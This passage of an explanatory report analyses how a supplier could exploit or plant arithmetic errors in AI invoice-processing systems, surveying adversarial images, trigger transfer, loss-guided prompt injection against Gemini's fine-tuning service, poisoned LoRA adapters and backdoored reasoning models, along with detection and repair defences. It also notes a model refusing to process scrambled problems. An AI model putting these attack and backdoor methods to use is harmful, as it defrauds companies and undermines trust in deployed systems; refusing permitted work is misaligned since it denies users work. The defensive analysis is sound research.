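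Unlike prefixes, small changes to pixels are usually invisible. Chen and colleagues made barely noticeable changes to images and asked three latent reasoning models questions about them. With white-box access, they reduced LVR's accuracy on the V* question set from 72% to 0.3%. Writing out the reasoning was only a partial defence, since the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which does so, fell from 42% to 9%.

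They then showed each model the images made on the other two. The table gives the accuracy on questions that all the models answered correctly with clean images, so 100% would mean the attack didn't transfer at all.

| Images made on | Model tested | V* | MMVP | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | Monet | 1.6% | 96.1% | 52.5% |
| LVR | SkiLa | 7.9% | 31.6% | 37.5% |
| Monet | LVR | 38.1% | 97.4% | 47.5% |
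| Monet | SkiLa | 33.3% | 94.7% | 55.0% |
| SkiLa | LVR | 6.3% | 17.1% | 30.0% |
| SkiLa | Monet | 0% | 97.4% | 42.5% |

Images made on SkiLa misled Monet on every V* question but almost no MMVP questions. The percentages suggest that each result rests on only 40 to 76 questions, but the gap is too large to be chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that image size may partly explain it. V* images average 1,125 by 773 pixels and MMVP images only 224 by 224, so an attack on V* has many more pixels to work with, as would an attack on a photograph of an invoice.

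All three models are built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so even the strong results show transfer only between closely related models. An attacker would conclude that transfer is nearly certain after testing a method on V*, but might give up after testing it on MMVP. Neither result would reliably predict transfer on photographs of invoices.

The closest published test to the invoice case is in *Skeletonization-Based Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision Language Model's Mathematical Text Recognition* (Yoshida, Adami and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered 40 images of equations by changing a few pixels along the strokes of the characters. They chose the pixels by trial and error on pix2tex, an open program that converts pictures of formulas into typesetting code. Then they uploaded the images to the web version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4, and asked it to transcribe the formulas.

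ChatGPT's transcription changed the meaning of the formula for 70% of the altered images and 28% of the clean ones, so the alterations account for about 42 percentage points, or 17 of the 40 images. This is a large effect for images made without any access to ChatGPT. However, the images were only 50 pixels high, and changing the same number of randomly chosen pixels along the strokes might have caused as many errors, so the result doesn't show that a search on pix2tex was necessary.

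In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, Banerjee and Saifuddin (2026) tested only white-box attacks, not transfer, but they included a random-noise control. The open model LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered 57% of questions about how objects in a picture relate to each other. Its accuracy fell to 36% when they altered the pictures using information from the model, but stayed at 57% when they added random noise within the same limits, so the drop came from the choice of changes and not their size. Accuracy on questions about single objects fell less, from 86% to 70%. Matching a price to the right row of an invoice also depends on how things in the picture relate, so it might be more fragile than reading the price.

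Yoshida and colleagues targeted how models read, rather than how they calculate. This could help the supplier, because recalculating from the digits the model extracted would not catch a misread 689, although comparing the invoice with the company's own order would.

### Inconsistent transfer

The belief that triggers transfer widely comes mostly from research on refusals. Meade, Patel and Reddy tested it on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024). They used white-box access to find triggers that made one model, or a small group of models, answer harmful requests, then tried those triggers on the other models. Some triggers transferred to some models, but no group produced triggers that worked consistently. Triggers made on the smaller of two Llama 2 chat models failed on the larger one, and vice versa.

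Repeating the same search produced different results. Of three triggers made using both Llama 2 models, two had no effect on either model. A study that reports only its best trigger can therefore make transfer look much more dependable than it is. Meade and colleagues recommend reporting how many searches an attack took and testing the resulting triggers on many models.

They are also cautious about results on closed models. They reproduced earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 and saw little transfer to GPT-4, but they point out that a company may have patched its model against a known trigger or may filter inputs before they reach the model. When an attack on a commercial service fails, researchers can't tell whether a patch or a filter stopped it, or whether the trigger would have failed on the model alone.

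The open models that resisted best had gone through extra training to refuse harmful requests, and there is no obvious reason why this training would make them multiply more reliably. The transfer of inputs that cause reasoning errors probably still varies between models and between searches, since the image results above show the same pattern.

Transfer also depends on the type of attack. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) concludes that attacks on a model's input can transfer where attacks on its internal representations fail. One explanation is that two models receive the same text but can store the same information in different ways. For example, if one model represents a large number as (1, 0) and another represents it as (0, 1), adding (1, 0) to the activations would mean something different in each model, while the written number would mean the same in both. A steering vector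 is therefore less likely than ordinary text to work on an unrelated model, which gives an attacker reason to prefer text.

### Current frontier models

Recent closed models cope well with many changes that defeat open ones. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, in 13 fixed ways, such as reversing the order of the words, mixing two problems together or writing the text in a zigzag. They told the models how to undo each change where needed and didn't tailor the changes to any model.

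Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro across the 13 changes, compared with 47% for the open model Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude 4.6 Opus fell by 52%, but mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text. If the text were an invoice, a refusal would delay the payment instead of increasing it.

The gap between open and closed models is evidence that failures don't always transfer. Qwen3-30B solved none of the problems under some of the changes. An attacker who used it to predict failures in other models would have listed those changes as certain to work, and would have been badly wrong about GPT-5.4. Gemini and Qwen3 also differed widely on two similar changes. When the experimenters wrote the text back and forth in rows, Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems and Qwen3 solved 16%. When they wrote it up and down in columns, Gemini solved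 65% and Qwen3 about 1%.

Golikov and colleagues also found a weakness that appears without scrambling. They gave models several unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last answer. Every open model they tested, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew, while the closed models lost less accuracy. An invoice with dozens of lines gives a model a similar series of tasks. A supplier has some control over the number of lines, and splitting an order into many would look normal.

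These changes were the same for every model. Attacks optimised to transfer can do better, and they can also work on newer closed models. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tested images altered so that a model would describe a different picture from the one a person sees. The attack succeeded on GPT-5.5 in 64% of cases when the model answered directly and in 70% when it reasoned at length first. The weak transfer that Balakrishnan and Phute found on older closed models therefore does not reliably predict how well newer attacks will transfer. *SEAL* (2026), which studied AI agents that use tools, likewise reports that some triggers made on open models still worked on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5, while another type transferred less well.

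A success rate for making a model describe the wrong scene can't be converted into a success rate for making it misread one digit or carry the wrong number. The supplier needs the new total to be higher but believable, and everything else on the invoice to stay the same, including the name and account number.

Inconsistent transfer is also less of an obstacle to an attacker who can test the results. Suppose each of ten inputs made on an open model has an independent 10% chance of misleading the closed one. The chance that at least one works is 65%. If the supplier knows which model the company uses and can open an ordinary account for it, ten queries would be enough to find any that work. Those inputs might still fail with the company's own instructions and image processing. Without such an account, the supplier would have to submit each attempt as a real invoice, and about nine of the ten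 would probably achieve nothing.

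## Access to commercial services and recorded misuse

A supplier can count a model's wrong answers through an ordinary account, but forced completion also requires scores for text that the supplier chose.

Some services return log-probabilities along with their answers. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies restricted these after researchers showed that attackers could use them. Some companies stopped returning them, and others return only a few. OpenAI, for example, gave them for the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Cohere, however, gave them for the whole vocabulary. Labunets and colleagues found that Google was providing scores in another way.

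### Losses from Gemini's fine-tuning service

Google let developers fine-tune Gemini models on their own pairs of inputs and outputs, and reported the training loss while the job ran. Labunets and colleagues requested so little training that the model hardly changed, so the reported loss reflected how likely the original model was to produce the output they had chosen. They could therefore perform forced completion on a closed model, using grey-box access that any developer could sign up for.

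In one test, they asked Gemini to repeat a three-word phrase and submitted four possible outputs. The reported loss was 16.1 for the correct phrase, and it rose to 41.7, 57.5 and 75.7 as they replaced more of the words. From experiments like this, they inferred that

reported loss = K(X) + T × ℓ.

Here T is the number of tokens in the output, ℓ is their average loss, and K(X) is an unknown amount that depends only on the input X. K can apparently be large. A model that is nearly certain to repeat a phrase should have a loss close to zero, so K probably accounts for most of the 16.1.

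K cancels out when two outputs are compared for the same input, so the difference between the reported losses for 329,342 and 339,342 would show which answer to 689 × 478 the model gives a higher probability, although asking it for the product would be easier. K can change between problems, so a lower reported loss on one problem doesn't necessarily mean that the model gives that answer a higher probability. This matters less for long outputs, because T × ℓ grows with length and K does not. On ten open-ended questions, the reported losses matched Google's own log-probabilities almost perfectly for long answers but were only a noisy guide to them for short ones.

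An invoice total is only a few tokens long, so ranking multiplications by these losses would have produced an unreliable failure map. The service also accepted only text, so it could not have scored a photograph of an invoice.

### Prompt injection with the leaked losses

Labunets and colleagues used the losses for prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that a model processes, such as a web page or an email. They took 40 injections from PurpleLlama, a collection of security tests from Meta, and searched for extra text that made each one more effective, using the losses to decide which changes to keep. They counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave the attacker's answer without mentioning the planted instruction.

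They also ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses. The table shows how often the injections succeeded.

| Model | Original injections | Search with random scores | Search with losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The success rates of 65% and 82% include injections that already worked and gains from trying many variations. Using the losses to guide the search added about 21 percentage points for each model compared with using random scores, or eight to nine of the 40 injections. Each injection's result came from its best round, which favours lucky rounds, but this was true of both searches. The CatAttack study had no comparable control, so this is better evidence that the search itself worked.

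The losses helped less when the injections were used on another model. Injections made on Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded 89.0% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 85.5% for those made with random scores. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, injections made on 1.0 Pro kept about half of the advantage, succeeding 56% of the time compared with 45%. An attacker would therefore benefit most from the target model's own losses.

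Some of the injections were meant to make the models report false numbers. One made Gemini report that the populations in a document added up to one hundred. Others were meant to make the models misstate the output of a short program, and succeeded about 80% of the time on Gemini 1.0 Pro but only 40% on 1.5 Flash. A supplier could similarly try to make a model report false numbers from an invoice by printing an instruction on it.

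In these cases, though, the model followed a planted instruction rather than making an error in addition. The study shows that scores from a closed service can guide a search for harmful inputs, but not that they can reveal which multiplications a model gets wrong.

The search was also cheap but slow. Fine-tuning was free at the time, and all the attacks together cost less than $10. Strengthening a single injection took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on 1.5 Flash.

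### Google's fix

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem on 18 November 2024, and Google restricted the service in early April 2025. Google set a minimum learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, so that customers could no longer request training that barely changed it. Google also required at least four examples per step, so that a reported loss no longer belonged to a single input. Labunets and colleagues describe these limits but do not report any attempt to get around them.

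Labunets and colleagues doubt that restricting customers' settings is a good general solution, because it would also hurt ordinary customers. Low learning rates can make training more stable, and developers need the losses to see whether training is working.

In April 2025 the researchers also compared the settings that several other services allowed. They concluded that some of these services did not rule out the same method, or had not until recently. OpenAI had tightened its limits around January 2025, before the researchers had sent it any report. They published success rates only for Gemini models, so the comparison shows only that the method might have worked on some of the other services.

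### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it stopped accepting new jobs from customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose access on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

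OpenAI's stated reason was that fine-tuning has become less necessary. In an email to developers, quoted by the software company Tessl, OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats". A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that the company also wanted to save money. Neither explanation concerns security, so any protection against misuse seems to be a side effect.

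The service may have been of little use anyway to someone mapping failures in OpenAI's newer models. A user in another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, wrote that only GPT-4.1 variants and o4-mini could still be fine-tuned. If so, customers could not fine-tune newer models such as GPT-5.4.

The withdrawal could also make it harder to correct a failure. Suppose a company uses a fine-tuned OpenAI model for invoices and discovers in February 2027 that it often skips partial products. The company could keep using the model but couldn't train a corrected version through the same service, so it would have to change the model's instructions, add a check or switch to another model.

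Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform, announced in February 2026 that current customers could continue fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Microsoft Foundry blog). GPT-4o is one of the weaker models in Balter and colleagues' benchmark.

### Tinker and open multimodal models

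OpenAI is closing its service, but other companies are making it easier to train and score open models. Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, lets customers train LoRA adapters without owning the hardware. On 12 December 2025, the company announced that it had opened Tinker to everyone and added two models that accept images, Qwen3-VL-30B and Qwen3-VL-235B. Balter and colleagues used Tinker's default settings to train their adapters for these models.

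Forced completion is a standard feature of Tinker. A customer supplies an input and the tokens that should follow it, and the service returns the loss and each token's log-probability, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions*. With an open model, this reveals nothing secret. Thinking Machines Lab says customers can also download the weights they train. The service's main functions cover training, generating text and saving the results, so steering activations would probably require running the model elsewhere.

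At the prices in Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing*, repeating the heuristic probe on 10,000 typed problems would cost about $13 with Qwen3.5-397B, a newer model that also accepts images. This assumes that each problem is scored with four openings and that a problem and one opening together take 50 tokens, for a total of two million tokens at $6.60 per million. Problems given as images would cost more because they use more tokens. Although repeating the probe would be inexpensive, the earlier probe gave little information about which problems the models would get wrong.

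Nobody can now repeat the original experiment on Tinker, because the service retired both Qwen3-VL models on 12 June 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Deprecations* recommends replacing them with newer Qwen models that accept images. The largest image-capable model on the service is now Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 12 times as many as Qwen3-VL-235B.

Tinker also offers Inkling, a model that accepts audio as well as images and could be used to extend the experiment to sound. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling with its full weights in July 2026. Balter and colleagues tried to analyse audio with a model from the Qwen3-Omni family but ran into technical problems.

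On 5 November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab let Tinker customers fine-tune Inkling 2 Small, a multimodal model, before releasing its weights (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*). As with Gemini, customers could at first train the model but not download it. The company planned to release the weights about a week later, after outside safety testing, and its *What's new* reports that it has since done so.

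Like Tinker, Fireworks AI sells training and offers a way to score chosen text. Its documentation describes how to get log-probabilities without updating a model's weights. The table compares the services. The entry for Google lists the limits in place just after the fix, and these may have changed since.

| Service | Date | Who can train a model | Scores for the customer's own text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
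| Google's Gemini API | April 2025 | Developers, with restricted settings | Training loss for at least four examples together | Labunets and colleagues |
| Microsoft Foundry, for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | February 2026 | Current customers | Not stated | davevoutila |
| OpenAI | May 2026 | Some existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Tinker | November 2026 | Anyone who signs up | Loss and log-probability of each token | Thinking Machines Lab |
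| Fireworks AI | Undated | Customers | Log-probability of each token | Fireworks AI |

If the company uses an open model and the supplier knows which one, scoring 689 × 478 on that model costs less than a cent and doesn't depend on transfer. If the model is closed, losses and adapters will probably help only if the results transfer to it.

### Recorded misuse

Balter and colleagues cite no real case in their warning, and Labunets and colleagues did not use their attacks outside their experiments. Their studies therefore don't show whether anyone has exploited a numerical failure in a deployed multimodal system, although someone could. A lack of public reports wouldn't mean that no one has, because such a case would be hard to recognise.

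To show that the supplier exploited the invoice system, an investigator would need evidence that the system calculated a wrong total and that the supplier expected it to. The company's payment records could establish that the total was wrong. The only evidence of what the supplier expected might be its queries to a model, which the company can't see. If the supplier ran an open model privately, no AI company would have those queries either.

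Even a provider with complete records might not notice anything suspicious. Labunets and colleagues point out that their fine-tuning jobs looked the same to Google as legitimate ones. A list of multiplications would look even less suspicious, since customers have many ordinary reasons to test a model's arithmetic.

Accidental errors would also make deliberate ones harder to spot. At GPT-5.4's predicted error rate of 0.8%, a company that processes 10,000 multiplications the size of the invoice's should expect about 80 wrong totals without any attack, and five more would not stand out. Errors that repeatedly favoured the same supplier would be more suspicious, but could also be accidental. Suppliers are more likely to complain about underpayment than overpayment, so uncorrected accidental errors will tend to favour them.

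Incident reports could also be ambiguous. If a supplier printed an instruction to approve a false total, that would be prompt injection and might involve no arithmetic failure. If a company reported only that its AI had miscalculated an invoice, readers couldn't tell whether the supplier had chosen the order because of a known weakness.

How strongly a lack of reports would count as evidence against misuse depends on how often cases become public. Suppose each case has an independent 5% chance of becoming public. With ten cases, there would be a 60% chance that none had become public. With 100 cases, the chance would be only 0.6%. A lack of reports would then be strong evidence against there having been 100 cases, but weak evidence against ten.

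The 5% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If the chance were 1%, all 100 cases would remain unknown 37% of the time. Companies probably investigate large losses more thoroughly than small ones, so a lack of reports would be stronger evidence against million-dollar thefts than against a few overpayments of $10,000.

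## Experiments with poisoned adapters and their detection

A supplier who searches for existing errors is limited to mistakes the model already makes. Planting an error would let the supplier choose the mistake, but only if the company runs the altered model.

An attacker can get a hidden fault into a company's model by training it into an adapter and sharing the adapter publicly. A company that wants an open model to process invoices, for example, might download an adapter from a site such as Hugging Face and load it onto a base model it already trusts. It can compare the base model's files with the official release, but it may have nothing to compare the adapter with. If the adapter is poisoned, the company installs the fault itself, so the attacker never needs access to its computers.

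The attacker can poison an existing adapter instead of creating a useful one. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) made poisoned copies of six public adapters that still did their original jobs. In place of the original training data, they used the adapters' own answers to generated questions. They then blended a heavily poisoned copy with the original, keeping the original's values where these mattered most for ordinary work. On four of the adapters, the backdoor was triggered accidentally 50–70% less often than with earlier methods. This helps an attacker because each accidental overpayment gives the company another chance to notice the fault.

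### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how many bad examples it takes to plant a backdoor. The adapters turned small text models into filters that label prompts as harmless or as prompt injections. Lelle started with 546 ordinary training examples, then added copies of some injections with a trigger phrase in front and the label changed to "harmless". If the backdoor works, the filter lets through any injection that follows the trigger.

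The table shows how often this happened for two sizes of Qwen2.5. Figures marked with an asterisk come from a single training run, and the others are averages of three runs.

| Poisoned examples | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0%* | 26% |
| 10 | 2%* | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100%* |
| 25 | 100%* | 100%* |

The smaller model passed 90% with 23 poisoned examples, about 4% of its training data, and the larger one needed less than 3%. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed between 94% and 99% however many poisoned examples Lelle used, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

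Results varied a lot between training runs. With 22 poisoned examples, the smaller Qwen model's success rate averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points across three random seeds. Lelle attributes the variation to which injections the seed selected for poisoning. But the seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment can't separate these causes. The variation is only a minor obstacle to an attacker, who can train several adapters and publish the one that works best.

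Adapters with a lower rank were harder to poison. With 25 poisoned examples, lowering the rank from 16 to 8 reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 53% without reducing ordinary accuracy. This helps companies that train adapters on data they don't fully trust, but not companies that download finished adapters, because the attacker has already chosen the rank.

### Spread beyond the trigger

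The trigger in most of these tests was a citation of a numbered technical standard. After training with 50 poisoned examples, the smaller Qwen model also let through 96% of injections that followed other citations from the same series, but only 17% of those that followed similar-looking citations of other standards. The adapter had evidently learned to respond to the name of the series rather than the general form of a citation.

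In two of three training runs on the same data, the adapter for a one-billion-parameter Llama model responded instead to the first word of the trigger phrase. Almost any text that began with that word activated the backdoor, including a nonsense phrase. When Lelle used a longer trigger made of common words on the smaller Qwen model, the backdoor worked 79% of the time, and none of the other kinds of text tested activated it.

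A backdoor meant for one supplier's name might therefore also respond to other names that share a word with it. The company would then overpay several suppliers, which would make the fault easier to discover. An attacker could check for this before publishing the adapter, but would have to guess which other names appear on the company's invoices.

### Detection by behaviour and by weights

Lelle tested two ways to detect a poisoned adapter without knowing its trigger. The behavioural check puts various phrases in front of known injections and records how often the filter calls them harmless. If rₚ is this rate for phrase p, the check uses the average of all the rates and the gap between the highest rate and the average:

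gap = max(rₚ) − mean(rₚ).

For example, if one phrase out of 20 always makes the filter fail and the others never do, the average failure rate is 5%, and the gap between that phrase's rate and the average is 95 percentage points. A backdoor that responds to many phrases raises the average instead.

The weight check doesn't run the model at all. For each matrix that the adapter updates, it computes the typical size of an entry in the update:

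s = √(sum of squared entries / number of entries).

An update with the entries 3, 4, 0 and 0 has an s of √(25/4), or 2.5. The check then measures how much s varies across the adapter's 196 updated matrices. In the smaller Qwen model, s varied slightly more in every poisoned adapter than in any clean one.

The table shows how many poisoned adapters each check caught, using thresholds that flagged none of the clean ones.

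| Check | Model | Poisoned adapters caught |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, with phrases similar to the trigger | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30 of 30 |
| Behaviour, without similar phrases | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25 of 30 by gap, 26 of 30 by average |
| Weights | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30 of 30 |
| Weights, best of 19 measures | Qwen2.5-7B | 9 of 19 |

The adapters that the behavioural check missed all had weaker backdoors, made with 15 to 19 poisoned examples. The thresholds also worked on small sets of adapters for the larger Qwen model and for Llama. But the gap measure failed completely when no test phrase resembled the longer trigger.

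The absence of false alarms is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because Lelle had only four clean adapters for each Qwen model and set each threshold just high enough to clear all four. A fifth clean adapter trained in the same way would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than the other four and being flagged by mistake.

More seriously, ordinary differences in training can affect the weight check more than poisoning does. In the larger Qwen model, changing the random seed moved the measure more than the poisoned data did. A threshold set for adapters of rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32. To use the check, a company would therefore need several clean adapters trained in much the same way as the one it downloaded, and it may not know how that one was trained.

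Neither check changes the adapter, so neither reduces its accuracy. The weight check takes less than a second, while the behavioural check has to run the model on many prompts. For an invoice system, a behavioural check could easily compute the correct products and compare the model's totals with them. It would be hard to guess whether a name, a date or something else triggers the fault.

### Planted errors in mathematics

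Lelle's backdoor changes a label, but the supplier wants a wrong number. Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, planted wrong answers in latent reasoning models, which don't write out their intermediate steps. Parekh altered whole models rather than adapters, changing one token's vector along with the model's other weights so that the model answered incorrectly whenever that token appeared.

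The table shows results for models with one and three billion parameters. The success rate is the share of problems, among those the model solved without the trigger, for which the trigger produced the planted wrong answer. Parekh used only GSM8K problems to plant the backdoor.

| Problems | 1B accuracy, before and after | 1B attack success | 3B accuracy, before and after | 3B attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
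| GSM8K | 34.0%, 34.0% | 100% | 50.0%, 50.5% | 99.7% |
| SVAMP | 61.5%, 62.0% | 94.4% | 73.0%, 73.0% | 99.7% |
| MultiArith | 97.8%, 97.8% | 98.9% | 100%, 100% | 100% |
| GSM-Hard | 9.5%, 9.5% | 100% | 11.4%, 11.5% | 99.3% |

This is strong evidence that a model can keep its ordinary accuracy while giving wrong answers on demand, even for kinds of problems that the attacker didn't train on. It is weaker evidence about invoices, where the supplier needs an error small enough to look plausible. The planted answers were thousands away from the correct ones, which a person would notice in most school word problems. According to Parekh, no commercial system used these architectures, and the standard method of poisoned fine-tuning, without the special vector, succeeded at most 24% of the time.

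Parekh tried five defences on a smaller model that solved logic problems, including adding noise to its internal vectors and removing some of its neurons. None brought the attack's success rate below 100% while keeping ordinary accuracy above 95%. Further training on clean examples at standard learning rates also left the backdoor almost fully effective. At a higher learning rate, the attack's success rate fell to between 0% and 69%, depending on another training setting, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 99% or above. A company could therefore sometimes remove such a backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but it would struggle to tell whether it had succeeded without knowing the trigger.

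A simpler check is to compare every token's vector with its counterpart in a trusted copy of the original model. The altered vector stands out, even without running the model. But this check would have missed Lelle's adapters, which change matrices inside the layers and leave the token vectors unchanged.

### Poisoned reasoning examples

A company that trains its own adapter can still pick up a planted fault from someone else's training data. Recalculating the answers would easily reveal wrong multiplication results. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) studied poisoning that this check would miss. They kept the questions and final answers correct and changed only the written reasoning between them, which affected how the model answered questions on another subject.

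In one test, researchers inserted remarks about online privacy into the reasoning for chemistry problems. The trained model then tended to recommend a particular product when users asked about privacy. Other tests planted false beliefs about chemistry or made the model import an unverified software library into its code. The attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time when 1% of the examples were poisoned, or ten of the 1,000 in the main training set.

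Scores on three tests of science and mathematics rose by 10–15% after training on the poisoned data. The gain probably came from the good reasoning in the data rather than the poison, but a developer who looked only at those scores would have a reason to keep the dataset.

Chaudhari and colleagues tried to filter out the poisoned examples by perplexity (e raised to the average token loss), which is high for text to which a model assigns low probability. The poisoned reasoning was fluent enough to pass the filter. Using another model to check whether the reasoning was consistent worked better, but only with settings that also rejected many clean examples. Discarding those examples can make the trained model less accurate, even when there is no attack.

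The experiment did not plant arithmetic errors. An advertisement can appear in almost any answer about privacy, but a supplier needs the model to write a specific kind of wrong number. It is unclear whether correct sums with altered reasoning could teach a model to make that error.

### Repairing a suspicious adapter

A company could try to suppress a suspicious adapter's backdoor instead of rejecting the adapter. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this with activation steering in *LoRA-Patch*. Their backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. A model's refusal direction is the average difference between its activations for harmful and harmless requests. They found that poisoned adapters changed this direction more than a clean adapter did.

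LoRA-Patch measures this direction in the trusted base model and in the model with the adapter. It then adds two vectors to the activations in the last few layers:

h′ = h + α₁b + α₂o.

Here b is the base model's refusal direction, and o is the part of the adapted model's direction perpendicular to b, with both scaled to length 1. For example, if b is (1, 0) and the adapted model's direction is (0.6, 0.8), then o is (0, 1). With a strength of 1 for b and 0.5 for o, the patch adds (1, 0.5) to every activation. Building the patch requires no knowledge of the trigger and took less than 20 seconds.

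The table gives averages over five kinds of backdoor in adapters trained on GSM8K.

| Model | Attack success | Attack success with patch | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K accuracy with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 39.0% | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 40.2% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% | 50.1% | 59.7% | 57.4% |

With the patch, 39% to 50% of the attacks still succeeded, compared with an average of 72% to 80% with the three existing defences that Huo and colleagues tried. The patch lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on average and by eight in the worst case. With adapters trained on a set of common-sense questions, it reduced attack success on Mistral only from 79% to 71%.

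An attacker who knows about the patch can also prepare for it. Huo and colleagues trained new adapters to keep the refusal direction close to the base model's. The patch cut attack success by only about a fifth on these adapters, compared with more than half on ordinary poisoned ones.

The patch is probably the wrong tool for planted arithmetic errors. Like NullSteer, it pushes the model towards refusing, which doesn't correct a multiplication error. Its small effect on GSM8K accuracy is reassuring for ordinary users, but also suggests that it leaves most calculations unchanged, including any that an attacker has corrupted. A version for arithmetic would need a direction that corrects calculations instead.

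### Making released weights resist harmful training

Scanning and repair take place after someone has altered a model. Some researchers instead try to prepare a model's weights before release so that harmful fine-tuning fails. A recent example is PATCHER, which *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced. PATCHER first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for hundreds of steps and records the resulting change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original weights, θ, to minimise

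w × ℓ(θ + δ) + (1 − w) × ℓ(θ),

where ℓ is the average token loss on safe answers to harmful requests, and w sets how much the attacked copy counts. If the loss is 0.2 for the original model and 1.0 after the simulated attack, a w of 0.5 gives 0.6. Lowering this number makes safe answers likely both before and after the attack. PATCHER saves time by using the same δ for many training steps.

The experimenters then attacked a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters by fine-tuning it on 200 harmful examples and 800 GSM8K problems. On one set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 18% of the time with PATCHER and 56% with standard safety training. The protection depended heavily on the attacker's data. With harmful examples from two other collections, PATCHER reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 37% and from 76% to 71%. PATCHER took 2.25 hours to train, compared with one hour for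 standard safety training. A parallel version took 1.55 hours but used more than twice as much memory as standard safety training.

Such protection may not last. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six other defences on four models by continuing the same harmful fine-tuning for longer. They tested each combination at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

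Even a rise of 0.02 counted as an increase, so this result doesn't mean that all the defences were useless. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528, so the defences made almost no lasting difference there.

The clearest exception was a defence called VAA on Zephyr-7B, where harmfulness never rose above 0.07. But the defended model was less capable from the start, scoring 43% on a set of general tests compared with 66% for the undefended model. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness rose despite the same defence, but the model's score on the general tests fell to 26%, roughly what guessing would give. An attacker who wanted a useful model would therefore have failed, even though the model had become more harmful.

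PATCHER was not among the six defences. Counting repeats, the attack in its main test showed the model about 1,600 harmful examples, while Zloczower and colleagues used 27,000, about 17 times as many. The PATCHER paper reports that the method also withstands attacks of other lengths, but that it weakens as the attacker uses more examples. The comparison isn't exact, because PATCHER's test attack changed all the model's weights while Zloczower and colleagues trained adapters, but it suggests that PATCHER needs testing against attackers with more data before anyone relies on it.

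Even perfect defences against harmful fine-tuning would not stop someone from using diagnostic methods to study arithmetic failures, because these defences try to preserve refusals, which multiplication doesn't involve. Models trained with PATCHER could still learn GSM8K about as well as models with standard safety training, as a developer would want. Someone could presumably also train them to favour one heuristic, or to make mistakes. Forced completion and steering don't change a model's weights, so defences against weight changes don't prevent either method. Blocking all further training on arithmetic wouldn't prevent them either, and it would stop companies from correcting their models' errors.

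### Triggers in photographs

The success and detection rates in these seven studies all come from text models. In a multimodal model, text and visual tokens pass through the same layers, so an adapter could probably learn to respond to something in a picture, such as a supplier's logo. Separate tests would be needed to find out how many poisoned examples that would take and whether the trigger would still work on a creased or badly lit invoice.

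Visual triggers would also make behavioural checks harder. Lelle's check worked best when the test phrases resembled the trigger, and a company can at least list the words that commonly appear on its invoices. But a trigger could also be a stamp, a typeface or the colour of the paper, and a company that tested only typed problems would miss these.

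## Trials of safeguards for numerical answers

Scanning an adapter may reveal a planted fault, but not an error that the model makes by itself. Checking the answers can catch both. A company can find out that the $339,342 total is wrong without knowing whether a backdoor, an altered photo or a badly carried digit produced it.

### Recomputation on an invoice

For the valves, recomputation works like this:

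1. The model extracts the quantity and the price from the photo: 689 and $478.
2. The code multiplies them and gets $329,342.
3. The code compares this with the model's own total.
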